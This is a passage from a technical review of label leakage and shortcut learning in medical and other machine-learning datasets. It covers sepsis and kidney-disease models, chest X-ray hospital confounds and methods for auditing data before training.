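Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals adapt to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. AUROC before the patient met sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. This suggests that it largely avoids the original's dependence on clinicians' orders. False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

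Dutta and colleagues found mixed results in 198,494 encounters at another health system. Performance barely changed when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. They conclude that the model held up before clinical recognition, which the culture and antibiotic results support better than the lactate result does. A second measure, which reflects how many of the flagged patients have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate analysis. This suggests sepsis was more common among the remaining patients, so some of the fall in AUROC may come from the changed mix of patients.

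The same study shows how much the definition of the outcome affects a model's score. One model, tested on one set of patients, had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

The label also limits what the good results can show. Both evaluations relied mainly or partly on Sepsis-3, a research definition under which an infection counts as suspected if the patient had both a culture and antibiotics. An early warning would help most for septic patients whom nobody suspected or treated, but they count as healthy under this definition, so the model's flags for them count as false alarms.

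According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Labels computed from the inputs

In some datasets, the label was computed from measurements that are also among the model's inputs, so it leaks regardless of when they were recorded.

Autism screening questionnaires are the clearest example. A common one has ten items, each scored 0 or 1, and a total at or above some cut-off c counts as a positive screen. If the dataset's label is the result of the screen and the inputs are the ten answers, a linear classifier can score 100% just by adding up the answers. It needs only a weight of 1 on each answer and a constant of −(c − ½), which make its output greater than zero exactly when the screen is positive.

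*Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit, found this exact form of leakage in data on toddlers and an approximate form in data from a related questionnaire. When the audit kept only demographic features, three different families of model scored within 0.04 AUROC of one another, so the information in the features limited performance more than the choice of model did. Removing the answers does not fix the label, which still records a screening result, and a clinician might not confirm the diagnosis.

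Doctors diagnose and stage chronic kidney disease partly from laboratory measures of kidney function, and many "early prediction" models use those measures as inputs. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) compared the same models with different sets of features. Without the leaking features, accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 97.5%. Features that only correlate with the diagnostic criteria raised the weakest model's accuracy by five percentage points. With features that are part of the definition, every model reached 98.75% to 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.

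The result is in the expected direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. All the accuracies are multiples of 1.25%, which is consistent with a test set of 80 people. On such a set, the best clean model would misclassify only two patients, so this dataset leaves little room for leakage to raise accuracy.

A model that recognises kidney disease from today's blood test may still be useful. According to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, such models are acceptable for automated classification as long as their scores aren't presented as evidence of early prediction. To show early prediction, a study has to measure people first and then wait to see who develops the disease.

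Sepsis labels can be circular in the same way, because the usual criteria are rules applied to vital signs and laboratory results. In the worst case, according to *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, a classifier would only repeat the guidelines. The review describes one team that avoided this by having clinical experts label the cases by hand. These labels were less precise in time, since the experts gave one per day and automated rules can give one per hour.

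Survey data on heart disease allow the best measurement of what leaking features contribute. In this case no formula links the label to the inputs. Some inputs are close relatives of the outcome instead, and may be consequences of it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used the answers of 442,067 people to a US health survey. Ten kinds of model tried to identify the 5.7% who had ever been told that they had had a heart attack. Published models on such data cluster around an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers fixed a series of shrinking feature sets before training anything:

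| Features | AUROC, range over ten models | Precision–recall area, range |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.891–0.893 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Without a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and without chest scans | 0.840–0.844 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Also without a previous stroke | 0.831–0.836 | 0.23–0.24 |
| Only the 15 items that people can report without a clinician | 0.818–0.823 | 0.21–0.22 |

Removing the two features lowered every model's AUROC by 0.05, while the choice among the ten models changed it by less than 0.005. The last column gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged people who are true cases, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.057. This measure fell much more, by over a third, when the two features were removed. AUROC can look good when an outcome is rare because most of the pairs it compares include a person who is obviously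 at low risk.

The study's title overstates the result a little, since an AUROC of 0.84 remained, though that performance may still include some leakage. The outcome is a heart attack at any time in the past, while many of the answers describe the respondent today, so a person's poor general health could be a result of the attack. Angina, however, may have begun years before the attack. Respondents report only that they have had both, and whether the angina is leakage depends on which came first.

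### When a clinician's action is a fair input

The usual safeguard against leakage, sometimes called the "no time machine" rule, is to exclude all data from after the moment of prediction. Davis and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that this is not enough. They judge a feature by, roughly, when and how often the model predicts (cadence), from what standpoint in time (perspective), and for which patients (applicability). They also accept that some leakage is appropriate.

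An order for antibiotics shows why all of these matter. The order will rarely be in the record when a model runs once, on arrival, but a model that runs every 20 minutes will eventually have it as an input for most septic patients. A hospital that looks back over last year's stays to count its sepsis cases can use the order freely, along with the discharge codes. If staff want to know which of the patients already on antibiotics are likely to get worse, the order is part of each patient's situation. It becomes a problem when the hospital buys the model to warn about patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis yet, because those patients, by definition, have no order in their records.

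The time rule doesn't catch this because the order already exists when the model makes its prediction. Yang and colleagues therefore separate two questions: whether a piece of information was available in time, and whether it exists only because someone had already formed a judgment. They cite work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models were given only administrative data and the activity of care teams, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. These models performed nearly as well as published ones that used full records. Staff activity evidently reflects much of the information about how sick a patient is. The time rule also doesn't catch labels computed from inputs, such as a blood test, because those inputs are available at the time of prediction.

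Lasko and colleagues defend the use of such information. They point out that a radiologist examining a film wants to know who ordered it and why, and no one calls this cheating. They see no reason to forbid a model from inferring the same things from the record, and they warn that removing every pattern that varies between hospitals could badly damage performance.

That argument holds for a model that stays where it was trained and supports decisions made after staff have acted. It is weaker in other settings. For example, a lactate order is informative in a hospital that measures lactate only when a doctor is worried, but not in one that measures it in everybody. A model can also be accurate about the care patients received and still be dangerous as a guide to changing it. Lasko and colleagues recount the history of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Patients with asthma were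 more likely than others to survive, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The model was right about their risk under usual care, but using its predictions to decide whom to send home could have been fatal.

### Fixing the prediction time

The first remedy is to decide when the model will make its prediction before choosing any variables. Ramadan and colleagues recommend this, and advise developers to go by the time at which the record system stored each value. Other times in a record can mislead. Suppose that a model has to predict deaths from what the hospital knows at midnight on the first day:

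| Variable | When it happened | When the system stored it | Usable at midnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 22:00 | 22:05 | Yes |
| Lactate result | Sample drawn at 23:15 | 00:40 | No |
| Diabetes code from an earlier stay | Years before | Before this admission | Yes, if nobody has edited it since |
| Pneumonia code marked "present on admission" | Before arrival | After discharge | No |

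Under US rules, coders add the "present on admission" flag in the last row after they have assigned the codes, so it reflects hindsight and doesn't prove that a diagnosis was known on arrival. Edited values cause a similar problem. A database that keeps only the final version of an entry cannot show what a doctor would have seen at midnight, even if the entry was created before then.

The time at which a model makes its prediction should not depend on the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a common design in which the data for septic patients run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while the data for everyone else run to discharge. The model can then learn that a long stay, or coming off a ventilator, means no sepsis. Making predictions at a fixed time, such as midnight, or at the same regular interval for every patient removes that cue.

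Sometimes the outcome needs to be redefined instead. If a family has decided to withdraw care, a model that predicts death when staff disconnect the ventilator is only detecting that decision. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide from 2025, suggests counting a transfer to palliative care as part of the outcome, so that the model has to predict the decision too. Local habits in ordering cultures and giving antibiotics also shape sepsis labels, so *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, recommends repeating the analysis with a definition that leaves antibiotics out.

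Ramadan and colleagues propose that every paper include a short "variable availability statement" that gives the source of each class of variable and the assumptions about its timing. Yang and colleagues raise a separate question that developers could address in the same statement, which is whether a value came from routine monitoring or from a test someone ordered because they were worried. Developers will often need both a clinician and someone who knows how the hospital's software stores its data to answer that.

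A hospital can check for leakage by running the model silently on live data. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's revised model this way, generating a new score every 15 minutes without showing it to clinicians. Codes that are assigned after discharge are missing during a silent run, so a model that depended on them will do badly, and the hospital can see this before anyone relies on the model for a patient.

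## How hospital and treatment marks stand in for disease in medical images

Besides the lungs, a chest X-ray can show the metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side, the position of the shoulders and any tubes that doctors have inserted. These details let a classifier score well without recognising disease. If sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals, details that differ between the hospitals predict the disease. If doctors have already diagnosed or treated the patient, the image may show what they did.

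### Hospitals with different rates of disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, then tested it on new patients.

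| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did no worse in Indiana than within either of the hospitals that supplied its training data. The pooled score is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. AUROC is computed over pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. A rule that ignores what the images show and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore gets 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of the pairs right. It ties another 25%, which count half, so its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

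The network could easily have used such a rule. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal side markers helped, but covering them would have left plenty of other clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

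The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

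### Sources that supply only one label

Mount Sinai and the NIH each supplied images with and without pneumonia, but in the training data for many early COVID-19 detectors, one source supplied only negative images and another supplied the positive ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to see what the models had learned.

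Their first dataset combined 112,120 NIH X-rays, none showing COVID-19, with 408 images collected from scientific publications and websites, most of them positive. The second looked safer because both halves came from the Valencia region of Spain: 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

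| Training data | AUROC, new images from the same dataset | AUROC, the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its performance above the chance level of 0.5, and the second lost about 60%. Drawing both halves from one region did not help.

The researchers used attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To test the effect of the side markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate of the probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the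 same size almost never had as large an effect. In other images, where the maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping them made no more difference than swapping random patches, so the network did not depend on the markers in every image.

Shortcuts may have raised even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, with AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher on both datasets. If either feature is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, it will raise the score on both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining score came from features like these.

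In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that each institution should supply both positive and negative cases. This prevents all the positive cases from coming from one institution and all the negative cases from another, but the pneumonia study shows that the proportion of positive cases also has to be similar across institutions. Datasets that take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another have the same problem, and each collection should supply both kinds in similar proportions.

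The way people assemble a dataset can also leave less visible cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to a single property of an image. In COVIDx, an early open dataset of COVID-19 X-rays, sharpness and contrast each helped separate positive from negative cases. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither cue, though they could still contain others.

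### Chest drains and surgical ink

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, which shows clearly on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

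The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as drained or not, and 80% had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, a difference not visible in the published overall figure of 0.87. The three figures may not be exactly comparable, since the overall one would be about 0.91 if all three were calculated with the same negative images. The network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless.

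As with an order for antibiotics, whether the drain counts as target leakage depends on when the hospital uses the model. In an emergency department, the diagnostic X-ray is taken before the drain is inserted, so the drain is leakage. On a ward that monitors treated patients, the drain is already in place and isn't leakage, but it is still a shortcut if the model is supposed to recognise the collapse itself. Because other hospitals also use drains, such a model may generalise well and still have little clinical use, as Zech and colleagues warn.

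The drain may not account for the whole gap between 0.94 and 0.77, because doctors may leave a small collapse undrained, and a small collapse is harder to see. A cleaner test would compare images of the same patient with and without the drain.

Such a test exists for skin cancer. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that had approval as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas without ink, photographed them again with ink, and then cropped the ink out of the second set. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

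| Images | Melanomas caught, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 benign moles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms on the same moles. The paper suggests that ink had appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images. Because every lesion in the second set had ink, the scores rose together. This pushed many benign moles over the threshold but left most of the ranking intact, so AUROC fell only slightly. The ranking would probably get worse in a clinic where only some lesions have ink.

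The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the original images without ink (3 against 17). Ink cannot explain that difference, so something else in the surrounding skin was probably also causing false alarms.

### Other reasons for a fall at a new hospital

A model with no shortcuts can still score lower at a new hospital because the mix of patients is different. Suppose a model recognises severe pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.95 and mild pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.75, and that healthy patients look the same everywhere. At a hospital where 80% of the cases are severe, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. At a hospital where only 20% are severe, it is 0.79. Lasko and colleagues point out that the score can also rise if the new hospital has more of the easy cases.

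A change in how common the disease is makes the predicted probabilities too high or too low, but does not by itself affect AUROC. Hospitals may also define the disease differently. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

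A model's performance can fall even between groups of patients from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 model had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, whose data were collected over a partly different period.

To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the link between the cue and the disease while keeping everything else the same. Zech and colleagues did this by drawing five training sets from their data. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of the patients had pneumonia in every set. Only the way those cases were divided between the hospitals differed:

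| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana patients and their labels were the same in every row, so neither can explain why the gap grew. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

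Other causes also lowered performance. A network trained only on images from Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Because it was trained at one hospital, it could not have learned to use the difference between the two, although it might have used differences between Mount Sinai's own departments.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether a difference in labels could explain their results. The images from publications probably showed visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. When the researchers counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the score on the other dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, leaving most of the gap.

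Researchers can't yet tell from these cases what a typical failure looks like. Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of the problem comes from avoidable errors in building models and how much from real differences between sites.

### Current foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and reused for many tasks. Some of these models learn by matching images with text, so they can look for a collapsed lung by comparing an X-ray with a phrase that describes one, even without training on labelled examples of the disease.

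CLIP-based models still detect collapsed lungs better when a chest drain is present. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several of them on NIH images, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the results as similar to those for the 2019 network. A likely reason is that the reports used in training mention drains and collapsed lungs together. As in the original comparison, however, the difference could arise because collapsed lungs without a drain are harder to detect.

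The drain problem is difficult to study because the large public X-ray collections did not originally record drains, so researchers often train a second network to find them. The network in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images, and the researchers discarded its less confident predictions. The network in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. Errors in these labels mix patients with and without drains, which will usually make the drain's effect look smaller than it is.

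Foundation models also encode much about where an image came from. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 models of blood cells. For every model, linear probes were at least 99% accurate at identifying which of four scanners had produced an image, but they averaged only 89% accuracy at identifying the cell type. The probes identified the scanner just as easily among cells of a single type, so differences in the mix of cells do not explain the result. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) likewise found that differences between sources could dominate the clinically relevant information in two models of brain activity.

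The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a classifier can contain information about scanners, hospitals and demographic groups without relying much on it, as with the speaker labels in Singh's film reviews. Judging by its title, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that a brain-scan model contains information about the site even before its main training. Some of that information must therefore come straight from the images, and finding it in a finished model is weak evidence that training taught the model to use it. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) accordingly measures how well a probe can identify the scanner separately from how well the diagnosis holds up on a new one.

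The classifiers in the blood-cell study did much worse on images from a new scanner, but this can happen even if the scanner never predicted the cell type in training. Each scanner shifts the model's internal numbers by a roughly constant amount, which can put a cell on the wrong side of a decision boundary learned from another scanner's images. Rescaling the numbers separately for each scanner corrects that part of the error without giving the classifier any new information about cells.

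## Checking data and test splits for leakage

An auditor can check a dataset for leakage before anyone trains the model that will use it. The checks need only the dataset, its history and a few very simple classifiers. Because they test the data, their results apply to every model later trained or evaluated on it.

### Known types and how much they matter

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of research practice from 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they counted 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code. They sort the errors into eight types:

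| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | Testing on the training examples |
| | Shared preprocessing | Generating extra examples of a rare class before splitting |
| | Shared feature selection | Using the test labels to choose features |
| | Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Stand-in for the outcome | Predicting high blood pressure from blood pressure drugs |
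| Test data unlike the cases of interest | Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period |
| | Dependent examples | One patient's images in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test |

The last type is a distribution shift, which many authors would not call leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates scores, and they cite the pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai as an example. They also reanalysed civil war prediction studies that had reported a large advantage for complex models. Once they corrected the leakage, those models did not perform substantially better than decades-old logistic regression.

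Some of these errors inflate scores much more than others. Sharma, who copied test rows into the training data, tested four other errors in the same way. Each of the 600 comparisons used a clean and a leaky version of one model on one split:

| Error | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | +0.024 |
| Feature selection before the split | +0.019 |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into training | +0.015 |
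| Rescaling features before the split | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values before the split | −0.001 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the examples in it. If someone computes the averages before splitting the data, each test example's own label becomes part of its input. In a category of c examples, that label makes up about 1/c of the average. Sharma used random categories with no relation to the label, so any systematic gain had to come from leakage. For logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 with about two examples per category and 0.006 with fifty.

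The two harmless errors use the test inputs but not the test labels. Sharma warns that such steps can still bias results in other settings. The benchmark left out illegitimate features, temporal leakage and shared patients, so it doesn't show that the errors at the top of the table are the worst in practice. In the survey data on heart attacks, two suspect features alone made a difference of 0.05.

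### Tracing every input

An audit should start by listing every input and label, along with who or what produced it, when, and from which source. A value is suspicious if it exists because of the outcome, or if positive and negative examples reached the dataset by different routes.

In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) examined a published model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.87. Five of its six most important variables were drugs for high blood pressure, so the model may have been finding patients whose doctors already knew about the condition but had not recorded it. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, because a strong predictor and a consequence of the outcome can look the same in the data. Identifying it requires knowing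 how each variable relates to the outcome over time, though an auditor can still use statistics to decide what to check. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form that requires researchers to argue explicitly that their data do not leak.

A dataset's documentation may omit the detail that causes leakage. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, audited Edge-IIoTset, a standard dataset for detecting attacks on networked industrial devices, on which published accuracies exceed 99%. Its makers had processed normal traffic and attack traffic separately. For an absent field, one process wrote "0" and the other wrote "0.0". The official instructions tell users to treat seven such columns as categories, which turns the two spellings into different features. Four of the columns were each enough to identify every attack, even though the recordings were sound and all the labels were correct.

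Five of six standard models scored exactly 100% on these data. After Galal corrected the spelling of zero and some other faults, the six models' F1 scores, which balance missed attacks against false alarms, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Common software reads both spellings as zero, so an auditor who loads the columns as numbers will not see the problem.

### Scoring each feature alone

Predicting the label from one column at a time can reveal such a flaw even if nobody knows its origin. A column that predicts the label almost perfectly is suspicious. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) scores a feature f by looking up each of its values v and guessing the most common label among the examples with that value:

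L(f) = Σ (n_v / N) × max p(y = c | f = v)

Here n_v is the number of examples with value v, N is the total number of examples, and the maximum is over the possible labels c. L is the share of correct guesses. Always guessing the most common label scores p_maj, that label's share of the data, so the paper rescales L to L* = (L − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj). An L* of 0 means the feature doesn't improve on that guess, and 1 means it determines the label.

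The mammogram contest shows two weaknesses of this score. In all three ranges of patient numbers, most patients had no cancer, so the lookup always predicts "no cancer" and L* is 0, even though ranking patients by the cancer rate in their range gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the auditor uses exact patient numbers instead of ranges, L* is 1, as it would be for any unique identifier, even a meaningless one. Computing AUROC on held-out examples avoids both problems.

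*PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public datasets on loan defaults, automates this kind of screening. No numeric column may have an AUROC above 0.95 or below 0.05, since a column that ranks almost every pair incorrectly reveals the label just as well. It also checks for missing values that predict the label and for categories made up almost entirely of defaults. The collection contains 19 datasets. Seven others were rejected, three of them because a feature revealed the label or a rule had generated the label.

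Limits like these catch only blatant leaks. The patient numbers and the missing diagnosis codes in the pneumonia contest, which had an AUROC of 0.84, would both have passed. A stricter limit would flag more predictors that are legitimate. Screening features one at a time also misses combinations of features that leak the target together, such as the port, berth and mooring date that identified a ship's turnaround time.

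### Training on an input that should not suffice

Some tasks require a model to compare two pieces of information, so neither piece alone should be enough to predict the label. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, two groups tested whether classifiers could predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

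Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied the SNLI dataset in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Crowd workers had read photo captions and written one hypothesis for each label. A simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers often used "nobody" or "sleeping" to contradict a caption, and general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" in hypotheses that followed from it. The example in their instructions had used both of these general words.

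*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested ten datasets with a model that reads only the hypothesis. On six of them, the model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, it reached 86.6% accuracy, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that read both sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that having language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers does not solve the problem.

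The same check works for other tasks with separable parts, such as multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, where a model can be given the answer options without the question. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to choose the part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch, and test it. If the model scores well above what it would get by always guessing the most common label, the data contain a shortcut.

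A model with the full input may not use that shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues found that the best of three full models scored 93.4% on examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, and concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But some examples in the first group may simply be easier. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this more directly by editing the context so that the correct label changed. The full models still used the context, even against strong cues in the hypothesis.

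Leakage can differ between models on the same data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's work and identifies the step where the agent went wrong. This should require comparing steps, but for one agent, a classifier that scored the wording of each step separately found the error in all 311 logs. The agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error in 310 of them, because of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors.

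General-purpose language models found 56% to 59% of the errors. When Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, the scores of the two general-purpose models they tested this way fell by at most nine percentage points. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels scored at least 99.7% before the change, and their scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Only the fine-tuned models depended heavily on the shortcut, although it was available to all of them.

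A weak partial-input baseline does not clear the data either. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| **Premise has C** | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| **Premise has E** | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

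Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so one word alone doesn't help predict the label. A model given both words can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

Real data contain weaker versions of this pattern. On SNLI, a classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its previous errors. One premise ended in "camera", and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. Given that noun, the classifier correctly chose "contradicts", apparently because children in the training captions who face a camera are usually smiling.

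### Counting words

A bag-of-words model receives only the count of each word in a text, not the word order. If it does well on a task that should need more than vocabulary, the dataset probably contains surface cues.

The clearest examples come from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in a language model's training data. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested classifiers that did not use the language model. These classifiers beat the best published methods on all eight datasets, though sometimes only narrowly. In one dataset, WikiMIA, the texts supposedly used in training came from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and the others came from pages on events in 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, a bag-of-words model identified 94.7% of the first group, compared with 43.2%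 for the best method that used the language model. Checking only for dates after 2022 identified 52.3%.

Any score above chance is suspicious in that task, because no one should be able to tell from the text alone whether a company trained on it. In harmful requests, though, some of the vocabulary is legitimate evidence of harm. A high bag-of-words score on such data means the test cannot distinguish a model that understands requests from one that only recognises words. The same applies to prompts collected to study evaluation awareness. A low score does not rule out cues in word order, layout or combinations of words.

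### Shuffling the labels

An auditor can also shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure. The features then have no real relation to the labels, so an average score clearly above chance means that information about the test labels is reaching the model. The shuffle has to come before every other step, because shuffling after feature selection would miss a leak in that selection. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* repeated the feature selection and training for each of 1,000 shuffles.

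Ordinary shuffling cannot detect an illegitimate feature. It breaks the link between a patient's death and a billing code just as it does for a real symptom, so the score falls to chance in both cases. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for such audits, therefore treats a gap between the real and shuffled scores as a sign that the data contain some signal, legitimate or not.

Shuffling labels by person can reveal whether a model recognises individuals. Suppose each person contributes several recordings, and a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set. The auditor assigns one random label to all of each person's recordings. The label is now unrelated to disease, but a model that recognises the person can still learn it from the training recordings and predict it on the test recordings.

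Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, tried this on simulated data with no disease signal. A random split of the recordings gave an AUROC of 0.80, and the median with shuffled labels was 0.77, so almost all the apparent success came from recognising people. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019), the group applied the test to phone recordings of 22 people's voices, half of them with Parkinson's disease. The scores with shuffled labels centred on 0.95, and the score with the real labels fell in the middle of them. On a finger-tapping task, the model scored higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, which suggests it had learned something about the disease as well as the people.

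This test requires each person to have a single label. It also misses cues from the hospital, because shuffling labels between people breaks the link between hospital and disease too.

### Splitting by patient, author or source

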